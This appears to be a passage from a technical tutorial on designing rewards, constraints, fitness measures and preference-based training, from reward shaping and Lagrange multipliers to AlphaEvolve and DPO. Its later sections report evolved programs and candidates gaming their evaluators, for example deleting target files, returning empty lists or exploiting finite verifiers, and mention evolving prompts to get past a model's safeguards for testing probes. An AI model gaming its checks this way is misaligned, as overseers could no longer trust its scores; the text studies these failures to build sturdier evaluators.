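4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount.

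The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. They are enough to guarantee a reward, since the designer can set each step's reward to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. This reward may depend on the whole history, but adding the fifth axiom makes it depend only on the latest step. The two-room task violates the fifth axiom, because mopping B is better than dusting B if the robot has dusted A, but worse if it has mopped A. A penalty on the variance of the total can violate it too. In both cases, the designer can fix the problem by adding information to the state.

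A critic of the reward hypothesis would do better to reject the independence axiom. For example, a designer might want as many deliveries as possible but allow at most one breakage a day on average.

| Plan | Deliveries | Breakages | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 1 | yes |
| Fast | 90 | 2 | no |
| Careful or idle, by coin toss | 25 | 0.5 | yes |
| Fast or idle, by coin toss | 45 | 1 | yes |

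The designer prefers the careful plan to the fast one, but reverses that preference when each plan is mixed with the same chance of an idle day. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind and another in which a constraint breaks continuity. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological goals work this way, as minimum levels to reach, and concludes that no single reward maximised in expectation can represent them.

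Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on why the designer set the limit. If each breakage costs the firm a certain sum, the limit was a crude substitute for that cost, and a reward that subtracts the sum for each breakage will satisfy independence. If the limit is a legal cap on average emissions, the law permits the reversal, and the designer needs the constraint itself.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates these results and compares rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two rewards mean the same if they produce the same ordering. The goals a reward can express also depend on how the rewards combine. Abel and Ho point to recent work on goals other than maximising an expected sum, such as keeping a total within a given range.

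### Rewards with several dimensions

The two-room task has another solution that leaves the state alone. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each action several rewards and sets a lower bound on the total for each. In Miura's solution, one action (mopping, say) earns (0, 0) and the other earns (1, −1). The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8. With a discount of 0.9 and a start in room A, the four policies earn:

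| Policy | First total | Second total | Meets both bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop both | 0 | 0 | no |
| Dust A, mop B | 5.26 | −5.26 | yes |
| Mop A, dust B | 4.74 | −4.74 | yes |
| Dust both | 10 | −10 | no |

Miura proved that bounds of this kind can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one. The proof uses up to one dimension per unacceptable policy, which is far too many in practice, but a few may be enough.

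A policy that chooses at random can meet the bounds without being acceptable. A robot that tosses a fair coin in every room earns 5 and −5, so it passes, even though it often does the same job twice in a row. Its average behaviour is exactly halfway between the two acceptable policies, so it meets any bounds on totals that they both meet.

Constraints are one kind of goal that a single fixed reward cannot express, and *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* describes a more general class, which includes pure exploration. For example, if a designer wants a robot to spread its time evenly over a building, a reward that is higher in some rooms draws it to those rooms, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes all policies equally good.

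### Weights, limits and priorities

Most designers have several aims and must decide how to combine them. Suppose a hospital robot can serve ward A fully, serve ward B fully, or serve each at 40%, because it loses time travelling between them. The three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for wards A and B.

The simplest method is a *weighted sum*, with weight w on ward A and 1 − w on ward B. The options then score w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, the third option never scores highest. The designer can select it with a *constraint*, by maximising service to ward A on condition that ward B gets at least 0.3. Only the second and third options meet that condition, and the third is better for ward A.

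*Strict priority* maximises the first aim and uses the second only to break ties. It picks (1, 0), which gives ward B nothing. It also violates continuity, because no gain on the second aim can make up for any loss on the first. Real estimates are almost never exactly tied, so the second aim will rarely affect the choice. Designers can instead allow a margin, which turns the rule into a constraint. If they keep every option within 0.6 of the best score for ward A, then maximising the second aim gives (0.4, 0.4).

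The comparison changes if the robot may choose at random. Tossing a coin each morning between the two wards gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better for both than the third option. Under the constraint, the best mixture serves ward A on 70% of days and ward B on 30%, for an average of (0.7, 0.3). The third option is then never the best choice, whether the designer uses weights or a constraint. But one ward still gets nothing each day, which the averages don't show. That is acceptable for clean linen but not for insulin, where the designer should apply the constraint to each day.

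Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, adds that random choices are hard to defend when someone asks why a customer or a driver got a particular treatment. But without random choices, even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is intractable in general.

### A price that adjusts during training

To train with a constraint, designers usually turn it into a penalty whose size changes:

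expected reward − λ · (expected cost − limit).

The number λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is the penalty for each unit of the quantity being limited. Training improves the policy using the current λ, then raises λ if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the policy is below the limit.

For the two wards, the score is the service to A plus λ times the amount by which service to B exceeds 0.3. Suppose each update changes λ by 0.1 times the current shortfall in ward B. When λ is below 1, serving A alone scores highest, ward B falls short by 0.3, and λ rises by 0.03. When λ is above 1, serving B alone scores highest and λ falls by 0.07. So λ stays close to 1, and the robot serves ward A in 70% of the updates and ward B in 30%. Averaged over training, the robot's policy is the best random mixture, but its policy at the last update serves only one ward.

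Fixing λ at 1 would not help, because at that value the two wards and every mixture of them have the same score. Szepesvári shows that this problem is general. Even with the ideal λ, the solution the designer wants may tie with others that break the constraint. A designer who wants the 70/30 mixture has to keep both policies and choose between them at random.

Adjustable prices are now used in training language models as well. In *LACONIC*, a 2026 experiment on answer length, *LACONIC* (2026) rewards a model for performing its task and limits the average number of tokens per answer. The limit applies to the average so that an olympiad problem can take up more tokens than simple arithmetic. In the standard version of the method, an answer of length L under a budget of B tokens is worth

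task reward − λ · (L − B)/B.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, and the model can either solve a hard problem in 6,000 tokens or give a wrong answer in 500. With λ at 0.2, the solution gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the wrong answer gets 0.15. With λ at 0.4, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.3, so giving up gets the higher reward. As the model gives up more often, its average length drops below the budget and λ falls again, whereas a fixed weight would stay at 0.4. If the budget is too small for the problems, though, λ will stay high and the model can meet the budget by abandoning the hard ones, so a designer should track accuracy on hard problems separately.

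*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed weights on the aims that a language model may trade against each other with adjustable weights (Lagrange multipliers) on the aims that must meet a required minimum.

### Guiding the learner without changing the task

A reward can describe the task perfectly and still be hard to learn from. If the only reward is at the goal, a robot that wanders at random may never reach it. Designers therefore add bonuses for signs of progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*.

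Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step that brings it closer. From four steps away, going straight to the goal earns 4 × (3 − 1) + 100 = 108. But a step towards the goal followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the robot can repeat this indefinitely. If it does so a thousand times before going to the goal, it earns 1,108, so without a discount it can always earn more by delaying its arrival. A discount factor of 0.99 happens to fix this case, because shuttling forever is then worth about 51 and going straight about 105. If reaching the goal earned only 30, going straight would be worth about 37, less than shuttling.

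Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point (1998, quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a bonus has to take to leave the task unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays

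bonus for moving from s to s′ = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

With a discount of 1, the bonuses round a loop s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₁ are

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0,

since each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is −3 times the distance to the goal, a step closer earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3. A step there and back then costs 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

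With a smaller discount, the discounted bonuses along a run of n steps add up to γⁿ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the sum is −Φ(first state) for every policy, so the bonuses don't change the ranking of policies. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

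The condition on endings is easy to overlook. In the grid with two parcels, a natural choice of potential is minus the distance to the large parcel. This is −8 at the small parcel, where a run can also end, so with a discount of 1 the bonuses would add 8 to the large parcel's advantage. Setting the potential to zero at both parcels removes this bias.

A good potential estimates how much reward is still to come. In one of the test grids Klassen describes, each step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the estimate were perfect, the robot would need to look only one step ahead.

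In practice, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has used simpler bonuses with no such guarantee. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 published studies of self-driving and found shaping in at least 13 of the rewards. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The reviewers examined eight of the shaped rewards closely, and none of the papers stated which part was the task and which was guidance.

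### Checking a draft

Many of the same driving rewards failed a much simpler test, which was to score a parked car above one that makes progress and then crashes. Suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A drive with four stretches of progress and then a crash scores 3, and a car that stays parked scores 0. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published rewards, and seven of them gave the crashing drive the higher score.

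A reward can rank these two outcomes correctly and still make far too much risk worthwhile. With 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, driving earns more on average than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. To lower that threshold to one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty has to be about a million. None of the nine rewards, one of which was for a racing game, required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. A huge penalty may teach a beginner to stay parked, but Knox and colleagues say training can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size.

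Experts often make these mistakes because they design by trial and error. In a survey that Knox describes, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their most recent reward this way. In a related study, experts wrote rewards for a simulated creature that needs food and water, and 83% scored each situation by how desirable it was, without working out the total reward a policy would collect over time. When the food and water were far apart, 53% of the rewards made the wrong behaviour optimal. People without AI training may not be at a great disadvantage. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that such people specified simple tasks about as accurately with rewards as with goals, though they strongly preferred goals.

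A designer can check most of a draft before any training:

1. List the outcomes that separate success from failure, and reward those instead of the behaviour that seems likely to produce them. Keep any shaping in a separate formula.
2. Choose rewards whose total has a plain meaning. With −1 per step, the total is minus the time taken. With 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the chance of winning.
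3. Write out a few runs by hand, including a success, a disaster, a loop and a run in which the system does nothing. Add up the rewards and compare the order with the one people would choose.
4. Calculate the risk of disaster at which acting and doing nothing are equally good.
5. Convert the discount into seconds or days, and check what happens to the best policy if a constant is added to every step.
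6. Find out whether the learning algorithm changes the rewards. Some algorithms clip them to a fixed range, which can make a penalty of a million no larger than the prize for arriving.
7. Ask what the reward can't detect. Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, points out that a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying.
8. For several aims, decide whether each limit applies on average or on every run, and whether the system may choose at random.

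Other faults show up only in training. If a system keeps putting off the end of a run, it probably gets more reward for continuing than for finishing. If the shaped total rises while the unshaped total stays flat, the system is collecting bonuses without getting better at the task. A reward that works with only one learning algorithm, or only in the layout where the designer tuned it, probably fits that set-up better than it fits the task. One expert in the food-and-water study first tried a reward that produced an average score of 138,092 with a common learning algorithm, then settled on one that produced a score of 1,031 with the same algorithm.

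## Writing a fitness measure for evolutionary search

Evolutionary search copies and alters the candidates with the best fitness scores. It suits designers who can test a finished candidate, such as the body of a simulated robot or a complete computer program, but can't say what each of its steps or outputs should have been.

### One generation

Suppose a courier wants a program that packs each day's parcels into as few vans as possible. The search begins with 100 simple packing programs, and one generation goes as follows:

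1. Score every program by running it on 50 days of past orders and counting the vans it saves compared with the present method.
2. Select parents, giving the programs with higher scores a better chance.
3. Vary the parents, for instance by changing a line at random or combining parts of two programs.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the new programs, usually keeping a few of the best old ones.

Nobody has to know the best packing for any day. As with the toy spam filter, the score doesn't need a slope, so any procedure that returns a number can supply it, including a simulator or a laboratory test.

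Evolutionary search needs many evaluations. With 100 programs and 500 generations, it runs the scoring procedure 50,000 times. If one run takes a second, a single computer needs about 14 hours. If it takes ten minutes, the computer needs almost a year, so a designer may have to accept a faster and cruder score.

### Selecting by size or by order

*Proportional selection* gives each candidate a chance equal to its score divided by the total of all scores. *Tournament selection* draws a few candidates at random and picks the best of them. Here are the chances of selection for four candidates, with tournaments of two in which the same candidate can be drawn twice:

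| Candidate | Score | Proportional | Proportional, after adding 100 to every score | Tournament, before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 24.6% | 6% |
| B | 2 | 20% | 24.9% | 19% |
| C | 3 | 30% | 25.1% | 31% |
| D | 4 | 40% | 25.4% | 44% |

Adding 100 to every score makes proportional selection almost random. If D scored 400 and the others kept their original scores, proportional selection would pick D 98.5% of the time, and the other candidates would soon disappear. The tournament column stays the same in both cases because tournaments use only the order of the scores.

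According to *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009), proportional selection is difficult to use because each problem needs its own rescaling of the scores. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes tournaments as the standard choice. A designer can adjust how strongly tournaments favour high scores by changing the number of candidates in each. With three candidates, D's chance rises from 44% to 58%.

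With tournament selection, a fitness measure only has to put the candidates in the right order. If the measure is a sum, the scale of each term still matters. Adding running time in milliseconds to the number of errors ranks programs almost entirely by speed, while running time in hours would hardly affect the ranking.

### Deceptive fitness

A fitness measure can give its highest score to the right solution and still lead the search away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable evolutionary search will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare such a problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer has to push their fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse.

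Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a corridor and has to reach position 10. A wall at position 8 blocks the way, and the only route to the goal begins at a door at position −4. If fitness is 20 minus the straight-line distance to the goal, a robot that stands still scores 10, one that drives into the wall scores 18, and one that reaches the door scores 6. Selection fills the population with robots that drive into the wall and discards any that head for the door. Measuring distance along the route would solve the problem, but the designer would already have to know the route.

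Lehman and Stanley's remedy, *novelty search*, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer describes each candidate's behaviour with one or more numbers, such as the robot's final position. The score for a behaviour x is its *sparseness*, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ).

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. Suppose earlier robots in the corridor stopped at positions 6, 7 and 8. With k = 2 and squared distances, which Lehman and Stanley used, three new robots score as follows:

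| Final position | Fitness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the wall) | 18 | 0.5 |
| −4 (the door) | 6 | **110.5** |
| 10 (the goal) | **20** | 6.5 |

The robot at the door now has the best chance of becoming a parent. It even outscores the robot at the goal, so the designer needs a separate check that stops the search when a candidate succeeds.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea by evolving neural networks that steer a simulated robot through two mazes. They kept the algorithm and its settings the same and changed only the score, which was closeness to the goal, novelty of the final position, or a random number. They also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, which had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as possible. In this task, the novelty score used the robot's position at every second.

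| Test | Scored by the objective | Scored by novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs that solved it | 3 of 40 | **39 of 40** | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | |
| Walking, average of 50 runs | 2.88 m | **4.04 m** | |
| Walking, best run | 6.8 m | **13.7 m** | |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while fitness-based search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, where a robot must first move well away from the goal to reach it, scoring robots by their closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. The walking result is less striking, and the novelty runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres. More than 40% of the fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, because a robot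 that lunges and falls gets further than one that is only starting to step rhythmically.

Novelty search still depends on the designer's knowledge, because the designer must choose how to describe behaviour. Final position is a good description for a maze because the task is to reach a position. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its fitness instead, so that all robots at the same distance from the goal counted as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. It did even worse when they removed the outer walls, since a robot could then find endless new places to stop in the empty space outside. The amount of detail in the description mattered much less, as recording 200 positions per robot instead of one made no significant difference.

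Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". It doesn't tend to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an ordinary objective to refine it. They also doubt that it suits classification, where nothing like walls or gravity limits how candidates can differ.

### Keeping different kinds of candidates

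*Quality-diversity* methods use fitness and variety together. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced one of the simplest, MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell stores the best candidate found so far whose features fall within it. The search picks a stored candidate, alters a copy of it, scores the copy and finds its cell. The copy enters the cell if the cell is empty or the copy scores higher than the candidate already there.

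In the corridor, the robot at the door would keep its place because it competes only with other robots that stop near the door. The finished grid is useful in itself, for example as a set of different gaits for a robot that may later damage a leg. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of features, and four features with ten levels each already make 10,000 cells. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations to fill its grid well.

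Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, reply that a designer can escape deception without measuring variety at all. They split the objective into parts and select parents with *lexicase selection*, which works like this:

1. Put the parts in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best score on the first part.
3. If several remain, keep the best of these on the next part, and so on until one is left or the parts run out.
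4. Shuffle the parts again to choose the next parent.

One of their tests was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. The ordinary score is the number of squares visited before the first mistake. This is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. Boldi and colleagues counted the squares separately in each region of the board. With four regions, three tours might score:

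| Tour | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 40 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 36 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 24 |

A tournament of size two that compares totals picks tour C 11% of the time. Lexicase selection picks C 25% of the time, whenever region 4 comes first, and A otherwise. It never picks B, which is second best overall but not the best in any region. Under lexicase selection, specialists like C therefore survive and can pass on what they do well.

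Boldi and colleagues gave each method the same number of evaluations and averaged ten runs. With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. They also tested a robot in a deceptive maze, adding up its progress towards the goal separately for each part of the floor. Lexicase selection reached the best possible score faster than MAP-Elites in this test, but never reached it when the objective was not split up.

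Splitting a maze by region gives the search information about position, which the MAP-Elites grid also used. However, splitting the objective by time instead worked about as well in the deceptive maze, so position can't explain the whole result. The choice of split mattered much more when the aim was to cover the maze with robots that use little energy. Splitting the score is easier to try if a designer wants one good solution, since many scores are already sums. MAP-Elites gives designers who want a range of solutions direct control over the kind of variety.

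### Two measures that went wrong

Researchers in digital evolution had long exchanged stories of searches that produced high scores in unwanted ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories from 90 submissions. The stories were chosen for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen. In two of the stories, the fitness measure left out something its designers took for granted.

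| | Simulated creatures (Karl Sims, 1994) | Program repair (GenProg) |
|---|---|---|
| What was written | Average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds | Number of tests passed, where the tests checked that the output was in sorted order |
| What was meant | Walk, crawl or find some other way to move along | Repair a faulty sorting program |
| What evolved | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault | A program that always returned an empty list |

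An empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, so it passed. Sims stopped the falling by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Such fixes can introduce new flaws. Krcah later bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which rewarded some for being tall and standing still. He then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but the creatures were long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Krcah could not tell this from the scores and found out by watching the creatures.

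In another GenProg experiment, the fitness measure compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the comparison then gave every program a perfect score. Here the formula was reasonable, but the programs could alter what it measured.

### Language models as the source of variation

Random changes break most computer programs. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model rewrite the better programs instead. Its methods for choosing among them come from the older research. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions MAP-Elites and "islands", populations that evolve partly separately.

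*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object with some extreme property. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. For one simple problem, beating the published bound cost only a few dollars in calls to a cheap model.

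These savings depended partly on what Georgiev and colleagues chose to score. A call to a language model takes far more computation than testing one graph or one arrangement of points, so they usually evolved programs that search for an object rather than construct it directly. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. A single call could therefore lead to tests of millions of objects. When they wanted a construction that works for every size, they scored each program on many sizes, so that a trick that worked for only one size would add little to the score.

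They also found that smooth scores sometimes worked better, although evolutionary search does not need a gradient. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, gives no more credit to two cylinders that almost touch than to two that are far apart, so selection does not favour the near miss. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful. Like a surrogate loss, such a score replaces the target measure only during the search, and the designer still has to check that the cylinders in the final arrangement touch.

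Georgiev and colleagues describe the choice of verifier, the program that checks and scores candidates, as critical. With a poor verifier, the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions. It also found loopholes, including in verifiers that checked only finitely many points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many. For instance, a verifier that checks whether a function is positive at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would accept cos(20πx), which equals 1 at those points but −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes arose when the evaluation relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

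### Revising the evaluation

Google DeepMind researchers met similar problems when they used AlphaEvolve for safety research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) searched for better *probes*, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their fitness measure was a weighted error rate on validation data. One large run scored about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible performance. A probe the researchers designed themselves did about as well.

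The improvement was smaller on test data than on validation data. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because the same design scores better from some random starting points than from others. A search through thousands of candidates therefore favours designs that scored well by chance. If 2,500 designs were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 3.5 points too high. Averaging four training runs per design would halve this excess but quadruple the computation. Kramár and colleagues reduced the noise by scoring each design over several runs.

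Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, which they needed for testing their probes. Some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluation counted a missing reply as a success. They changed it to count a missing reply as a failure. They found such surprises common, and settled into a routine of starting with a small run, comparing the winners on measures that the search had not optimised, finding out why those measures lagged behind, and only then starting a larger run.

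### Building an evaluator

A designer can find many loopholes before the search does by scoring deliberately useless candidates, such as an empty output, a program that crashes, one that never finishes, or a robot that falls over. Anything that isn't a valid answer should get the worst possible score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve candidates sometimes raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of value.

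Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians with access to AlphaEvolve, who created more than 2,300 experiments in three months. A full experiment can take thousands of model calls over several days, so the researchers built a test stage in which users run the evaluation on their own computer and inspect the result as a picture. A second model checks for known ways of cheating. In earlier internal tests, the user's description of the problem was sometimes wrong at first, and so was the set-up generated from it. Users also changed their minds about what they wanted when they saw the early results, which advance checking cannot prevent.

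Candidates must not be able to alter the evaluation, as the deleted target files show. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), where a language model improves the software around an AI agent, the model can read expected answers and validation scores but can write only to that software and its own workspace. The scoring programs run elsewhere. Read access helps the model diagnose failures, but the final comparison then needs problems the model hasn't seen.

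The information that candidates receive also needs checking. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search for a quantity that tracks progress through a procedure in algebraic geometry. In the first few runs, candidates relied on a count of certain objects created so far. This count indicates how long the procedure has been running, whatever the geometry, so a candidate could score well without measuring real progress.

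One false high score does more harm in evolutionary search than in a simple list of results, because the cheating candidate becomes a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the descendants of such a candidate can take over the population. In the paper's system, a separate AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluation, and candidates it flags as cheating cannot become parents. This check can make mistakes, so a person should still examine the best-scoring candidates, preferably with a stricter verifier that is too slow to run during the search.

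Some requirements should be scored separately. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that predict how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. They wanted to learn from the programs as well as predict with them, so they scored both accuracy and an estimate of the effort needed to understand the code. The search produced a range of compromises between accuracy and simplicity, and the researchers studied the simplest programs among the most accurate.

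Finally, a designer should check whether selection contributed to the result. A capable language model may find a good solution just because the search calls it tens of thousands of times. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling, in which the model makes separate attempts without building on earlier winners, can often match evolutionary search with far fewer tokens. Independent sampling needs an evaluator only to pick the best attempt at the end, so it is worth trying before a long evolutionary run.

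## Scoring open-ended answers with preferences, checkers and rubrics

The score for an essay, a piece of code or some advice can come from people who compare answers, a program that checks them, or a language model that grades them against a list of criteria.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No fact settles the question, as one would for the name of a president, but most readers can still pick a favourite. Training on such choices usually goes like this:

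1. Fine-tune a language model on good sample answers. The result is the *reference model*.
2. Have it write two answers to each of many prompts.
3. Ask people which of the two they prefer.
4. Train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a number that predicts those choices.
5. Train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Step 4 needs a formula that turns two rewards into a prediction. Most designers use the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952:

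chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being picked. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The training loss is −ln of the chance the formula gave to the choice the person made. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks the first answer and 1.31 when they pick the second. This is the pairwise logistic loss used for ranking, with human choices in place of labels. Since only differences count, comparisons can't show whether two answers to a prompt are both good or both terrible.

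### Reward minus a penalty

The reward model has learned only from answers like those of the reference model, and may be badly wrong about others. Step 5 therefore usually maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy‖reference model),

where the policy is the language model in training and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty also keeps the policy from settling on a single high-reward answer.

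This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives answer y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(reward of y / β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward and substitute the result into the objective. It becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(policy‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so the total is highest when the policy equals π*.

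Suppose the reference model writes only two answers, equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The solution then depends on β as follows:

| β | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At β = 0.5, the first answer's weight is e², or about 7.4, times the second's. At β = 0.1, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the second's. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 1, then at β = 0.1 that answer's probability relative to the others is about 22,000 times what it should be.

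The reference model also limits what training can achieve. If it writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and that answer's reward is 1 higher than every other answer's, training with a β of 0.5 raises its frequency to about seven in a million. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, training cannot raise it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to remove the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

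reward of y = β · ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z.

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because it sums over all possible answers. But it is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. The designer can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the formula and train on

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) ], with

d = β · ln(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β · ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)).

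This is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, the policy moved from 50% and 50% to 88% and 12%. These figures give d = 0.5 · ln(88/12) ≈ 1, the difference in rewards that produced them.

DPO needs only a set of comparisons and an ordinary loss, and it doesn't require generating new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as the standard reinforcement-learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. But the loss depends only on d, which can rise while both answers become less likely. For example, if the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to a tenth, d rises by β · ln 5. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

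### What the formula assumes about people

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model:

- anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C
- a single number captures how good an answer is
- the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two numbers
- comparisons are independent of one another and of who makes them.

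A group can violate the first assumption even if every member satisfies it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a case with three people, which these orders reproduce:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts a 50% preference in every pair, although two-thirds of the raters prefer one answer to the other. One alternative is to learn the preferences directly and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy chooses each answer with equal probability.

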